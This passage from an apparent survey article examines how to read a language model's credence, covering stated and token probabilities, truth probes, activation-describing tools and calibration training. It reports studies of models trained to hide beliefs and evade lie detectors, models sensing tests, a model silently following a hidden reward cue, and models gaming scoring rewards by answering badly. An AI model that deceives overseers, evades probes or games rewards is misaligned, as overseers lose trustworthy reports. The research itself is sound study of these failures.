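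Reasoning makes the problem worse in one respect, since two wrong answers to the same question are more likely to match when reasoning mode is on. Althoubi found this in all ten comparisons, across 74,944 samples. It did less practical harm than it might have, because reasoning also left fewer questions on which the samples disagreed enough for a vote to matter. Still, agreement among a reasoning model's answers is weaker evidence that they are correct than it seems.

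### Can the trial's three numbers be reconciled?

A credence of 0.60 could explain all three results. The stated probability would then be right. The token probability of 0.75 would be too high because of assistant training, and the temperature correction brings it back to 0.61. The 18 yeses could arise if the model reaches a slightly different probability each time it reasons, and says yes whenever that probability is above 0.50. If these probabilities follow a bell curve centred on 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.08, about 89% of them will be above 0.50, which fits 18 out of 20.

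But a credence of 0.75 would also fit. The token probability would then need no correction, the stated number might be low because training had rewarded caution about medicine, and more variable reasoning would explain the two "no" answers. We can't tell which explanation is right from the three numbers alone.

The analyst could also ask for a probability at the end of each of the twenty lines of reasoning to see whether the results cluster around 0.60, and test the temperature correction on similar trials with known outcomes to see whether it suits this model. Whatever the results, the share of yeses is a poor estimate of the chance of success, since even a human specialist who puts that chance at 0.60 might say yes every time.

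### How the readings compare in experiments

Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) made the widest comparison in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*. They gave multiple-choice questions in seven languages to 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They measured calibration by grouping answers by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. Token probabilities of the option letters did best, followed by agreement among ten samples, and then by hedging phrases such as "probably", which they converted into probabilities based on how people interpret them. Stated percentages did worst, and some were below 25% on questions with four options, which makes little sense for the answer the model picked as the best of the four.

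This ranking depends on the type of question, and probably on the model too. When Terranova and colleagues removed the options and let models answer freely, token probabilities and hedging phrases were both very poorly calibrated, with average gaps of 0.54 and 0.49. Assistant training made token probabilities and sampling frequencies worse calibrated but stated confidence better calibrated.

A more direct test is whether the readings rise and fall together. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared stated confidence with option probabilities in 30 models on eight tasks. Across the questions within a task, the average correlation was 0.135, so either number is a poor predictor of the other. The correlation is low partly because the numbers bunch together. If a model states 90% nearly every time, and its option probabilities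 are nearly always close to 1, there is little variation to correlate. The result therefore shows that stated numbers lose information, but not that a separate belief lies behind each reading.

Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance?*, used questions with undisputed answers. They described a fair die to a model, ended the text with "The die lands on face", and recorded the probability of each number as the next token, which they call the model's "Revealed Belief". They also asked the model a multiple-choice question about the probability of a given face. For a single die, the stated answers were almost always right, but the next-token probabilities favoured face 1. These probabilities shifted further if the text mentioned an earlier roll, even when it included a statement that the earlier roll had no influence.

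The name "Revealed Belief" presumes that the probabilities of a model's completions show what it believes. The probability that a text continues with "1" depends on what people tend to write about dice, and a writer inventing a roll need not choose each face equally often. The completions may therefore favor some faces even if the model's credence is the same for each. But stated answers weren't always more accurate than completions. When Mondal and colleagues added that the die had landed on an even face, the completions gave the odd faces almost no probability, while five of eleven models got the multiple-choice question wrong nearly every time.

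In the study, models asked to complete a random choice between lettered options favoured A, so offering the options (A) True and (B) False may inflate the probability of "True". The analyst can swap the letters, ask again, and average the two results.

### Asking for a whole distribution

A single estimate doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. An expert estimating what share of trials of a certain kind succeed can give her answer as a Beta distribution, which has parameters α and β and a mean of α/(α + β). Beta(6, 4) and Beta(600, 400) both have a mean of 0.60, but the first carries about as much weight as 10 past trials and the second as much as 1,000. Ten new failures would lower the first mean to 0.30 and the second only to 0.594.

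Selby, Iwashita and colleagues (2024), in *Had enough of experts?*, asked several models for distributions of this kind, called priors because they describe beliefs held before seeing the data. The weight α + β varied more between models than between subjects. Llama models gave cautious distributions, GPT models gave more confident ones, and Mistral 7B occasionally gave an α of 1,000 or more. The researchers also repeated an exercise in which six psychologists had described the correlations typical of their fields. The models' distributions had little in common with the psychologists'. GPT-4 gave a single symmetric hump, while the other models put most of the probability at the two extremes, which is implausible for psychology.

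Selby and colleagues also tested priors against weather records. They asked for the distribution of December temperatures and rainfall in 25 cities, then counted how many days of records a simple statistical model needed to predict better than the language model's prior. In many cases the statistical model needed only two days, the fewest the test allowed.

Elicited priors can be useful all the same. Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2025), in *AutoElicit*, wanted to predict urinary tract infections in people with dementia from sensors in their homes. Their predictive model multiplies each measurement, such as night-time waking, by a weight and adds up the results. They asked a language model for its best guess of each weight and for the uncertainty of that guess, as a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. They did this with 100 versions of the instructions and combined the replies:

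p(θ) = π₁N(θ; μ₁, σ₁²) + … + π₁₀₀N(θ; μ₁₀₀, σ₁₀₀²)

where θ is the weight, N is a bell curve, and the π's are shares that sum to 1. With these priors, the predictive model reached good accuracy more than six months earlier in the study than it did with an uninformative prior. The infection data were private, so the language model can't have memorised them.

Capstick and colleagues then checked whether the language model used the prior it had stated when it made predictions. They gave GPT-3.5-turbo invented measurements, told it to predict outcomes as a linear model would, and worked out which weights best reproduced its predictions. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (maximally different), the stated and implied priors differed by 0.15 to 0.39 across five medical tasks. The implied weights were often close to zero, as if the model had little information about the illness. The researchers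 suspect that it had the information but failed to use it when predicting. GPT-3.5-turbo is old, and a newer model might be more consistent.

### Access, and which reading to use

Disagreement between readings doesn't prove that models lack access to their own credences, since there may be no single credence for the stated number to match. Token probabilities aren't a standard of truth for judging stated credences either, and Zhang and colleagues explicitly decline to use them as one. But stated numbers often leave out information that the model's other outputs contain, as with the Heathrow drivers, and we would expect this if access were poor. *AutoElicit* found the reverse, that the model's statements contained knowledge missing from its predictions, so an analyst shouldn't assume that a model's other outputs are always better informed than its statements.

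An investor should use whichever measure of the model's credence has best predicted the outcomes of similar trials. For questions with fixed options, token probabilities are a good starting point if they are available and the analyst tests them in the same prompt that will be used for the real question. If only text is available, asking for a probability on a 0–20 scale, perhaps several times, is better than counting how often the model answers yes. Sampling frequency is more useful when nobody can list the possible answers beforehand, such as when asking which side effect will force most patients to drop out. Scattered answers are then a good reason to doubt the model's answer, but unanimous answers are only weak evidence that it is right.

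The stated probability matters most for checking the assistant's honesty, because it is the only one of the three that the assistant tells anyone. The other two can give reason to doubt it. If the assistant tells investors 0.85 while its token probability for the same claim stays near 0.60, the gap deserves investigation. It doesn't prove dishonesty, because Kim and Kang showed that changing the prompt alone can move a token probability by much more than this.

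## Can a credence be read from inside the model instead of asked for?

An analyst who doubts a human specialist's credence of 0.60 can only ask her more questions. With a language model, anyone who has a copy can also record the numbers it computes while it processes a statement about the drug trial, and look for a pattern that indicates the model's credence in that statement. Developers can do this with their own models, but outsiders need a model they can download, so the method doesn't help an investor who consults a commercial assistant through a website.

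### How to build a truth probe

A model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents every token by a list of numbers called activations. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, has 32 layers, each with 4,096 numbers per token. Researchers usually take the list for the last token of a statement, because only that token has received information from all the others.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, start with statements they know to be true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France." They run each one through the model and save the activations h of the last token at a chosen layer. They subtract the average activations μ, then fit one weight per number so that

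p = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

comes out near 1 for true statements and near 0 for false ones. Here w is the list of weights, and the dot means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results. They test the finished probe on statements they held back.

Suppose the statement about the drug trial produced only three numbers, which are 0.5, −1.0 and 0.8 after the subtraction, and the weights are 1.2, 1.4 and 0.5. The weighted sum is 0.6 − 1.4 + 0.4 = −0.4, and σ(−0.4) is 0.40. The model wrote 0.60, so the two figures differ on whether the trial is more likely to succeed or fail.

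The probe's 0.40 shows, at most, that the model's activations contain information pointing that way. The model may not use that information when it answers, so the 0.40 may not be what it really thinks. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) explain why in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. A man who forecasts share prices using only the advice of an uncle who is always wrong could do well by reversing that advice. His forecasts would contain only his uncle's information, yet they would be the opposite of his uncle's opinions. A probe can likewise use the model's information to reach a credence the model doesn't hold, because the fitting procedure penalises the probe for its errors and leaves the model unchanged.

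### What else a probe may have learned

A probe may also have learned something that merely correlates with truth in its training statements. That would explain why Levinstein and Herrmann's probes did badly on negated sentences. The probes trained only on affirmative sentences were 37–41% accurate on negated facts. Guessing would have scored about 50%, so whatever the probes had learned partly reversed when the sentence contained "not". Levinstein and Herrmann then added the affirmative versions of the test sentences to the training set, along with 550 negated sentences about companies, but accuracy rose only to 53–60%.

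More varied training sentences would probably help with negation, but Levinstein and Herrmann think the underlying problem is harder to fix. They compare it to training a classifier to tell cows from camels with photographs in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. The classifier may learn to recognise grass instead of cows. Similarly, a truth probe could learn "true and socially acceptable to assert" or "true and commonly believed". To separate these from truth, researchers would need many statements that are true but obscure, unpopular or disputed, which are the hardest for them to label.

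The labels also reflect the experimenter's beliefs, including any mistaken ones, and the probe learns to predict the labels. One of the datasets included the statement that humans have five senses, which isn't clearly true. If the labels contain enough popular errors, a probe that tracks popular belief will score better than one that tracks the truth. An analyst who applies such a probe to the drug trial may be measuring what people would generally say about drugs of this kind.

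### Finding a truth direction without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels by using a fact about logic, that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Their method is called contrast-consistent search. For each yes-or-no question they write two statements, x⁺ with the answer "Yes" and x⁻ with the answer "No", and record the activations for both. They subtract the average of the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" statement and the average of the "No" activations from each "No" statement, so that the probe can't simply detect which word is there. They then fit a probe p that makes the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all the pairs:

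[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term, for consistency, is zero when the two scores sum to 1. A probe could achieve this by answering 0.50 to everything, so the second term, for confidence, penalises the lower of the two scores unless it is close to zero. The loss works out like this for a few pairs of scores:

| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency | Confidence | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
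| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The probe's final answer is the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻). Swapping p(x⁺) and p(x⁻) in every pair leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues scored each probe under both readings and kept whichever scored higher.

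Across ten sets of questions and five models, the method was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time, after a correction for favouring one option, and probes trained with labels reached 83.7%. Another test put wrongly answered questions before the real one, to push the models towards wrong answers. Most models were unaffected. For UnifiedQA, the accuracy of its answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the method's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%. So UnifiedQA's activations still carried the right answers to some questions it answered wrongly.

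Even when this method works, it doesn't recover credences. If the model's credence in the trial's success is 0.60, the faithful scores are 0.60 and 0.40, but the table shows that 0.99 and 0.01 have a far lower loss, so fitting pushes the probe towards those scores whatever the model's credence is. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probe can at best show which of the two answers the model favours. The loss isn't a proper scoring rule, and using one would require the true answers, which the method was designed to work without.

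They also found that a probe can reach a low loss without tracking truth at all. When they applied the method to simple sentences and their negations, one probe had a loss of 0.003 but was right only 57% of the time, and the lowest possible accuracy under this scoring method is 50%. Its average score was 0.990 for affirmative sentences and 0.012 for negated ones. It had learned to detect negation, even though the subtraction was supposed to prevent this.

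A better subtraction might fix that case, but consistency alone can't single out truth. For any property, such as being widely believed, the probability that a statement is true and has the property, plus the probability that it is false or lacks the property, is always 1. A probe for "true and widely believed" therefore passes the consistency test as well as a probe for truth does. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) states the hidden assumption that once the difference between "Yes" and "No" is removed, the most prominent remaining difference is the model's knowledge, but nothing guarantees that this is true.

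### Do newer probes work on new kinds of question?

Probes did better on negation in more recent experiments. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on affirmative sentences about cities at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. They measured how often a probe scored a true statement above a false one, where 0.5 is chance and 0 means every pair is ranked backwards. From layer 4 to layer 10, probes that were nearly perfect on affirmative sentences got close to 0 on negated ones. By the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both. Early layers seem to represent mainly whether a sentence is affirmative or negative, with truth becoming separate from this in later layers.

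This can't fully explain the earlier failures, because Levinstein and Herrmann used layers near the end of their model. They also used a different model, more varied sentences and a more complicated probe, and any of these could matter. A complicated probe may be unnecessary, since *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that simple probes are enough when a model represents truth distinctly.

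Probes did much worse when the model had to work something out. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on a version with two cities scored 0.57 on the version with five, barely better than guessing. A probe trained directly on five cities scored 0.82, so the information was in the model's activations but in a different direction. Probes trained on one-step sums also did worse on two-step sums, and worse again on three-step sums. Forecasting a drug trial means weighing the mechanism, the earlier results and the design of the study, which is more like the counting task than like recalling which country Paris is in.

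Whether a probe transfers also depends on the subject. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes transfer between different collections of general-knowledge questions, but that specialised domains have their own truth directions. A probe trained on capital cities may therefore be little use for questions about pharmacology.

The prompt also changes the truth direction. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a statement, the direction for simple facts became nearly perpendicular to the original. However, probes trained on arithmetic then worked better on facts. An analyst should therefore ask the model to judge the statement, and train the probe on prompts with exactly the same wording. All these results come from models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and larger models, or ones that reason at length, may behave differently.

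### When the inside and the answer disagree

A well-tested probe may still give 0.40 where the model wrote 0.60. Liu, Casper and two co-authors examined such disagreements in 2023. According to a summary by Poulis and colleagues, they found three kinds of disagreement, and the probes were often better calibrated where the model's output was uncertain. Dishonesty is therefore a less likely explanation for many of the gaps, because a liar is usually fairly sure that what she says is false, and these models seem to have been uncertain and to have expressed it badly.

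*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) offers newer evidence that models represent more about their own uncertainty than they state. Guo and colleagues trained a model to state better confidence figures after answering factual questions. The average gap between its confidence and accuracy fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while its accuracy hardly changed (34.5% to 35.8%). The training left the model's internal representations largely intact and mostly changed what the model did when writing the figure. Guo and colleagues infer that training exposed a weak confidence signal that was already present. This is plausible, although the training might also have taught the model to compute a new signal from information it already had. The signal concerns whether the model's own answer is right, not whether a drug will work.

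To test whether a probe can detect deliberate misreporting, researchers need a model that believes the opposite of what it says, and independent evidence that it does. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) reports that most models trained for such tests don't meet this standard, and introduces 13 that do. Each learned to hide a belief that still appeared in its written reasoning. Cooney compared four detection methods: two kinds of activation probe, a classifier based on token probabilities, and a judge that reads the reasoning. Across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all four worked better on more capable models when a prompt told the models to lie. When models had been trained to lie, every method except the judge did much worse. The judge still scored 0.82, where 0.5 is chance, but it had an advantage because the 13 models were chosen for having readable reasoning. Cooney concludes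 that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

Regulators should worry more about exaggeration that is trained in than exaggeration that is prompted. If a drug company trains its assistant by rewarding optimism about the company's products, the assistant can exaggerate without being told to, and probes that detect prompted lies may miss it. Training can also teach a model to evade the probe. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) includes one such model and recommends using internal readings only alongside other checks.

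Probes can also fail when a model is playing a role. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models answering as characters whose beliefs contradict reality, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the eight probes they tested failed to flag the falsehoods reliably. The probes did especially badly when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same character. This suggests that some earlier successes came from probes detecting an instruction to play a dishonest part.

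### Translating activations into text

A researcher has to decide beforehand what a probe will look for. Newer tools describe activations in words, so they can reveal things nobody thought to look for. *LatentQA* trains a second language model to answer open-ended questions about a model's activations, using examples with suggested answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) needs such examples only to get started. It trains two copies of the model together. The first turns a list of activations into a short description, and the second tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training rewards both copies for an accurate reconstruction, on the theory that this is possible only if the description captures what was in the activations.

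This procedure doesn't require the description to be true, and often it isn't. For example, given a passage about Korean historical records, the tool may name a chronicle the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about details, and that claims recurring over several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be right. But they could check only claims about the text the model had read, and a false claim about what the model believes would be much harder to catch.

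The researchers therefore tested some of the descriptions by changing the activations. In one experiment, they told Claude Opus 4.6 in its background instructions that even numbers earn a reward, then asked it for a random odd number. It nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though the tool's description did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference between them to the model's activations at a single token. Opus 4.6 then gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than after a random change of the same kind. The edit contained no instruction to choose odd numbers, so it seems to have changed how the model interpreted the situation.

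The nephew's forecasts lacked this sort of evidence, which shows the model using the state that the tool describes. The method is still unreliable. A similar edit, meant to make the model end a couplet with "mouse" instead of "rabbit", worked about half the time. The state also represented something the model had just read, with no sign of how strongly the model believed it. No comparable experiment has moved a model's credence about a future event from 0.60 to 0.40 and checked whether its advice changed to match.

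Fraser-Taliente and colleagues came closer to measuring a credence when they looked for signs that the model suspected it was being tested. Nobody can observe that suspicion directly, so they varied conditions that ought to affect it and measured the share of conversations in which a description mentioned a test. That share was higher when the model really was being tested, and it fell when the researchers made the test more realistic, even where the model's own writing hardly mentioned the possibility. The measure shows whether suspicion is more common in one setting than in another, but it doesn't give the probability the model assigns to being tested in a particular conversation.

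Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less written reasoning to check. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring that inspects activations directly. One early example of such work is an improved "lens" that lists the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe it in *Circuits Updates* and ask readers to treat the result like preliminary work shared at a lab meeting.

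### When an internal reading may overrule the stated probability

The analyst can test the probe like any other forecaster, by comparing its Brier score with that of the model's stated probabilities. This requires collecting past trials, training the probe on some of them, and scoring both sets of forecasts on the rest. The trials must have reported their results after the model's training data ends. Otherwise the activations may already encode the outcome, which would make the probe look far better than it would on an unfinished trial. If the probe scores better, the investor should use its 0.40 rather than the model's stated 0.60.

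Someone checking the assistant's honesty needs more evidence before claiming that it believes 0.40. The probe should work on other questions about drugs, under the same prompt, and give about 0.60 for the statement that the trial will fail. It should give the same reading when the assistant plays a salesman. Most importantly, altering the state the probe reads should change what the assistant says and recommends. No published probe has passed all these tests for forecasts, so for now a reading of 0.40 justifies questioning the assistant further but not accusing it of dishonesty.

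The case for overruling the model's answer is stronger when the matter is already settled. Suppose the trial has failed, the failure was in the model's training data, and the company's assistant still tells investors that success is likely. The probe then has to detect a remembered fact, the task probes do best. If it clearly detects the failure in the middle layers, and the assistant's written reasoning also mentions the failure, an auditor can reasonably trust this evidence over the answer.

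## Can a model be given a reason to report honestly?

An analyst who can't verify that the assistant's reported credence of 0.60 is sincere can try to give it an incentive to report honestly. Proper scoring rules provably do this for human experts, but it is hard to find anything that works as a reward for a language model.

### Why a proper scoring rule rewards honesty

Suppose a specialist has a credence of p in some event and reports r. Her expected Brier penalty, which came up earlier, splits into two terms:

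p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

The term p(1 − p) reflects her uncertainty about the event, and nothing she says can reduce it. The term (r − p)² is zero if she reports her credence and positive otherwise.

Under the logarithmic score, the penalty is −ln r if the event happens and −ln(1 − r) if it doesn't. Her expected loss is −p ln r − (1 − p) ln(1 − r). Its slope, (1 − p)/(1 − r) − p/r, is zero only at r = p, so she again minimizes her expected loss by reporting her true credence. The table shows her expected loss if her credence is 0.70. The last column uses absolute error, where the penalty is the distance between r and the outcome (1 or 0).

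| Report | Brier score | Log score | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 1.00 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |

Absolute error isn't a proper scoring rule, though it is easily mistaken for one. A forecaster scored by it does best by claiming to be certain. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that one recent method for training language models uses an absolute difference as its reward, and so doesn't necessarily encourage calibration.

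Even under a proper rule, overstating a credence by 0.10 raises the expected Brier loss by only 0.01, and an expert with money in the company might gladly accept that. The proof therefore assumes that the expert cares only about her average score. A forecaster who wins a prize only for coming first may do better by reporting extreme credences, even though this worsens her average score.

### Announcing the rule in the prompt

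The easiest way to apply a scoring rule to a model is to tell it that its forecast will receive a Brier score. But the model isn't paid, and the conversation is over by the time the drug trial's results come out, so the score makes no difference to the model that gave the forecast.

The announcement may still change the answer, since any change to a prompt can. Developers train assistants to do what users ask, and mentioning scoring amounts to asking for a careful forecast. The announcement would then work as an instruction, for reasons unrelated to the proof, and an assistant with some reason to distort its answers would still have that reason. Yamin and colleagues tried announcing a squared-error rule in an experiment relevant to whether models act on the probabilities they state.

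*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compared instructing a model to analyse its uncertainty with rewarding it under a scoring rule. A small model trained only to answer correctly had a calibration gap, the average difference between confidence and accuracy, of 0.37. Telling it to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence reduced the gap to 0.34. A model trained on the scoring rule had a gap of 0.03, or 0.09 when told to skip the analysis.

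### Training on the score

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by making rewarded replies more likely, is the nearest thing to paying it. The developer can base the reward on a proper scoring rule.

Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, did this with the log score. After their model answered a trivia question, they froze the answer, had the model state its confidence from 0 to 10, and rewarded only that number. Since the log penalty for a fully confident error is infinite, they kept the confidence used for scoring slightly above 0 and below 1.

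They froze the answer so that training wouldn't affect its accuracy. Otherwise, a model can improve its score by answering badly. Suppose it has a 50% chance of getting a question right and is scored only on the Brier score. If it honestly reports a confidence of 0.50, its penalty is 0.25. If it answers "Unknown", which the grader will mark wrong, and reports a confidence of 0, its penalty is zero. When Tan and colleagues trained a small model on the Brier or log score alone, it learned to do this almost every time. Its accuracy fell to nearly zero, even on easy maths problems that it could otherwise get right 95% of the time.

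Damani and colleagues prevent this by adding a reward of 1 for a correct answer. A model that has a chance p of being right, and says so, can then expect

p − p(1 − p) = p²

which is higher the larger p is, so it does best by giving its likeliest answer with an honest confidence. The balance between the two rewards matters. If the Brier penalty counts double, the expected reward becomes p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1), which is negative for any p below 0.5, and it pays to give up on hard questions. Tan and colleagues observed this too. With the double penalty, accuracy on one set of questions fell from 63% to 53% for the easy ones and from 21% to 10% for the hard ones, compared with training on correctness alone.

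This loophole exists because the model chooses the answer that it then rates. Forecasting the drug trial is safer in this respect, because the analyst chooses the claim and the model supplies only the probability. A developer could train on past trials with the Brier score alone.

*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) asks a model for its confidence twice, before it reasons and after it answers. The model's reward for the first report is 1 − (r − s)², where r is its stated confidence and s is the share of its several attempts at the question that succeed, because at that point it can only judge how hard the question is for it. The reward for the second report is 1 − (r − c)², where c is 1 if this particular answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. On new kinds of question, reasoning informed the smaller model's second report, but only a little. Its confidence rose by an average of 5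 percentage points between the two reports when its answer was right, and fell by 3.6 when it was wrong.

Training also has trouble correcting confidence levels that the model rarely states, because it can only reward replies that occur. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their replies, and that this bunching at higher values persists through training. One model trained with the reward of Damani and colleagues was 39.1% less accurate on a hard set of maths problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

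They address this by showing the model examples of low and medium confidence before reinforcement learning starts. They sample 50 answers to each question and give each answer a target confidence halfway between the share of the 50 that were right and its own score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 60% were right, the right answers get a target of 0.80 and the wrong ones 0.30, so the average across all 50 is 0.60. They then train on equal numbers of examples for each target value. Adding this step to the method of Damani and colleagues reduced the calibration gap from 0.14 to 0.09 on maths and from 0.31 to 0.18 on other subjects.

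The table compares models of 7 or 8 billion parameters before and after training. The row for Wang and colleagues gives results for their extra step combined with the reward of Damani and colleagues.

| Study | Trained on | Calibration gap | Accuracy | Gap on new kinds of question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bani-Harouni and colleagues | Trivia | 0.35 → 0.02 | 63% → 63% | Medical exams 0.45 → 0.11; common sense 0.28 → 0.29 |
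| Damani and colleagues | Questions about supplied passages | 0.53 → 0.03 | 40% → 62% | Average of six sets 0.40 → 0.21 |
| Finlay and colleagues | Maths | 0.21 → 0.03 | 76% → 78% | Graduate science 0.42 → 0.09; trivia 0.28 → 0.08; obscure facts 0.72 → 0.30 |
| Wang and colleagues | Maths | 0.34 → 0.09 | 59% → 67% | Average of eight sets 0.47 → 0.18 |

Training on the score clearly improves calibration on the kind of question used in training, with little loss of accuracy. In the last three rows accuracy rose because the reward also included correctness, and training on correctness alone reached similar levels (63%, 79% and 64%). On new kinds of question the gap usually shrinks but often stays large, and in one case it didn't shrink at all. A model trained to be calibrated on trivia and maths may still be badly calibrated on drug trials, so the analyst has to test it on drug trials.

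A small calibration gap can also be misleading. Finlay and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model with a simplified version of another method, and its gap was 0.023, almost the same as the 0.022 from their own method. But the model gave right answers higher confidence than wrong ones only 51% of the time. It had apparently learned to give a confidence close to its overall accuracy for every question, like the expert who gives every drug trial 60%.

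The choice of proper scoring rule also matters, although honest reporting earns the best expected score under all of them. Tan and colleagues designed some rules that penalise slight overconfidence less than slight underconfidence, and others that do the reverse. The models they trained mostly erred in the direction that their rule penalised less. Training evidently stops short of the optimum, so the penalties for small errors affect where it stops.

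### Does the trained model report a belief or predict its success?

The proof about the specialist uses the same formula as the model's training, but p means something different in each. For the specialist, p is her credence, and she expects to do best by stating it even if it is wrong. In training, the reward depends on outcomes, so p is how often claims of a given kind turn out to be true. If a model has a credence of 0.60 in claims of some kind and 75% of them are true, training pushes its stated probability towards 0.75. In Murphy's terms, training rewards quality, and the stated probability will be consistent with the model's own judgement only if that judgement also moves.

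A model could learn to state well-calibrated numbers without consulting any belief of its own. Keeling and Street reported the worry that it might merely imitate a calibrated person. Damani and colleagues trained a second model to read the first one's working and answer and predict whether the answer was right. On the passage questions, the second model had a calibration gap of 0.07, against 0.03 for the model trained to rate itself. On maths both had a gap of 0.10, and the second model was better at telling right answers from wrong ones. So a model might rate its own answers using cues available to an outside observer, such as the obscurity of the question's subject.

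On new kinds of question, however, the self-rating model did better, giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones 68% of the time, against 58% for the outsider. Damani and colleagues suggest that the model may be drawing on the same internal information it used to find the answer. This would fit Guo and colleagues' finding that training seems to expose a confidence signal the model already had. But Damani and colleagues offer two other explanations, including that written reasoning about uncertainty helps, and their experiment doesn't distinguish among the three.

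They also found a sign that the model's confidence numbers are inconsistent with each other. They sampled several answers to the same question and added up the model's confidence in each different answer. If only one answer can be right, the total shouldn't exceed 1. It stayed close to 1 on the kind of question used in training, but went above 1 on other kinds. The model was rating each answer separately, without lowering its confidence in one answer enough when it was more confident in another.

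For many purposes, none of this matters. An investor would rather be told 0.75 than 0.60 if 75% of such trials succeed, and a doctor deciding whether to check an assistant's answer only wants to know how often such answers are wrong.

Training may also change what the model believes. A bonus gives a specialist a reason to state her credence without changing it, whereas reinforcement learning alters the same parameters that produce the rest of the model's behaviour. If the trained model states 0.75 and also gives advice and makes plans that fit a credence of 0.75, an interpretationist would say that its credence is now 0.75 and its report is sincere. The score can't establish this because it depends only on the stated number and the outcome, so anyone checking the model's honesty also has to look at its other behaviour.

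### Questions that nobody can mark

Some questions never get an answer. If a company never tests its drug at double the dose, nobody can score a forecast of what would have happened. Peer prediction methods are designed for such cases. They score each respondent by comparing her answer with other people's.

The best known is the Bayesian truth serum, which Prelec (2004) introduced in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*. Respondents choose an answer and also predict what share of the others will choose each answer. Someone who chooses answer k earns

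ln(actual share choosing k / average predicted share for k)

plus a separate score for the accuracy of her predictions. (The average is a geometric mean.) Suppose 40% of specialists say the double dose would have worked, when the average prediction was 25%. They earn ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47 each. If the average prediction for "no" was 75%, the 60% who said no earn ln(0.60/0.75) = −0.22. The rule favours answers that are more common than people expected, even if they are in the minority.

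This encourages honesty because people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. McCoy and Prelec (2017), in *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions*, describe a survey that asked students whether they would walk around campus wearing a sign saying "Repent". Those who would wear it predicted that 61% of the others would too, and those who wouldn't predicted 30%. A student who refuses expects 70% to refuse. But she can guess that the willing students predict fewer refusals, about 39%, which brings the average prediction down to about 59%. She therefore expects refusing to be more common than predicted, and so expects a reward for answering truthfully. A willing student can reason in the same way about wearing the sign.

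The predictions can also reveal that a majority is wrong. In an example based on McCoy and Prelec's, 80% of people would say yes if the true answer were yes, and 70% would say yes even if it were no. If 70% say yes, that is evidence that the true answer is no. An analyst who doesn't know these percentages can estimate them from people's predictions.

Paying people according to their truth-serum scores has made their answers more truthful. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* tested this with questionnaires that asked people which brand names and scientific terms they recognised, a third of which didn't exist. But the method rests on demanding assumptions, which Prelec (2019) lists in *"Truth serum" mechanisms for survey research*. Respondents must have private opinions and want nothing except a high score, and those with different opinions must draw different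 conclusions about other people.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted peer prediction to language models. Several models answer a question, and a separate model, the predictor, estimates how likely another participant's answer is, both before and after it reads the answer under test. The answer under test earns

ln P(other answer | this answer) − ln P(other answer)

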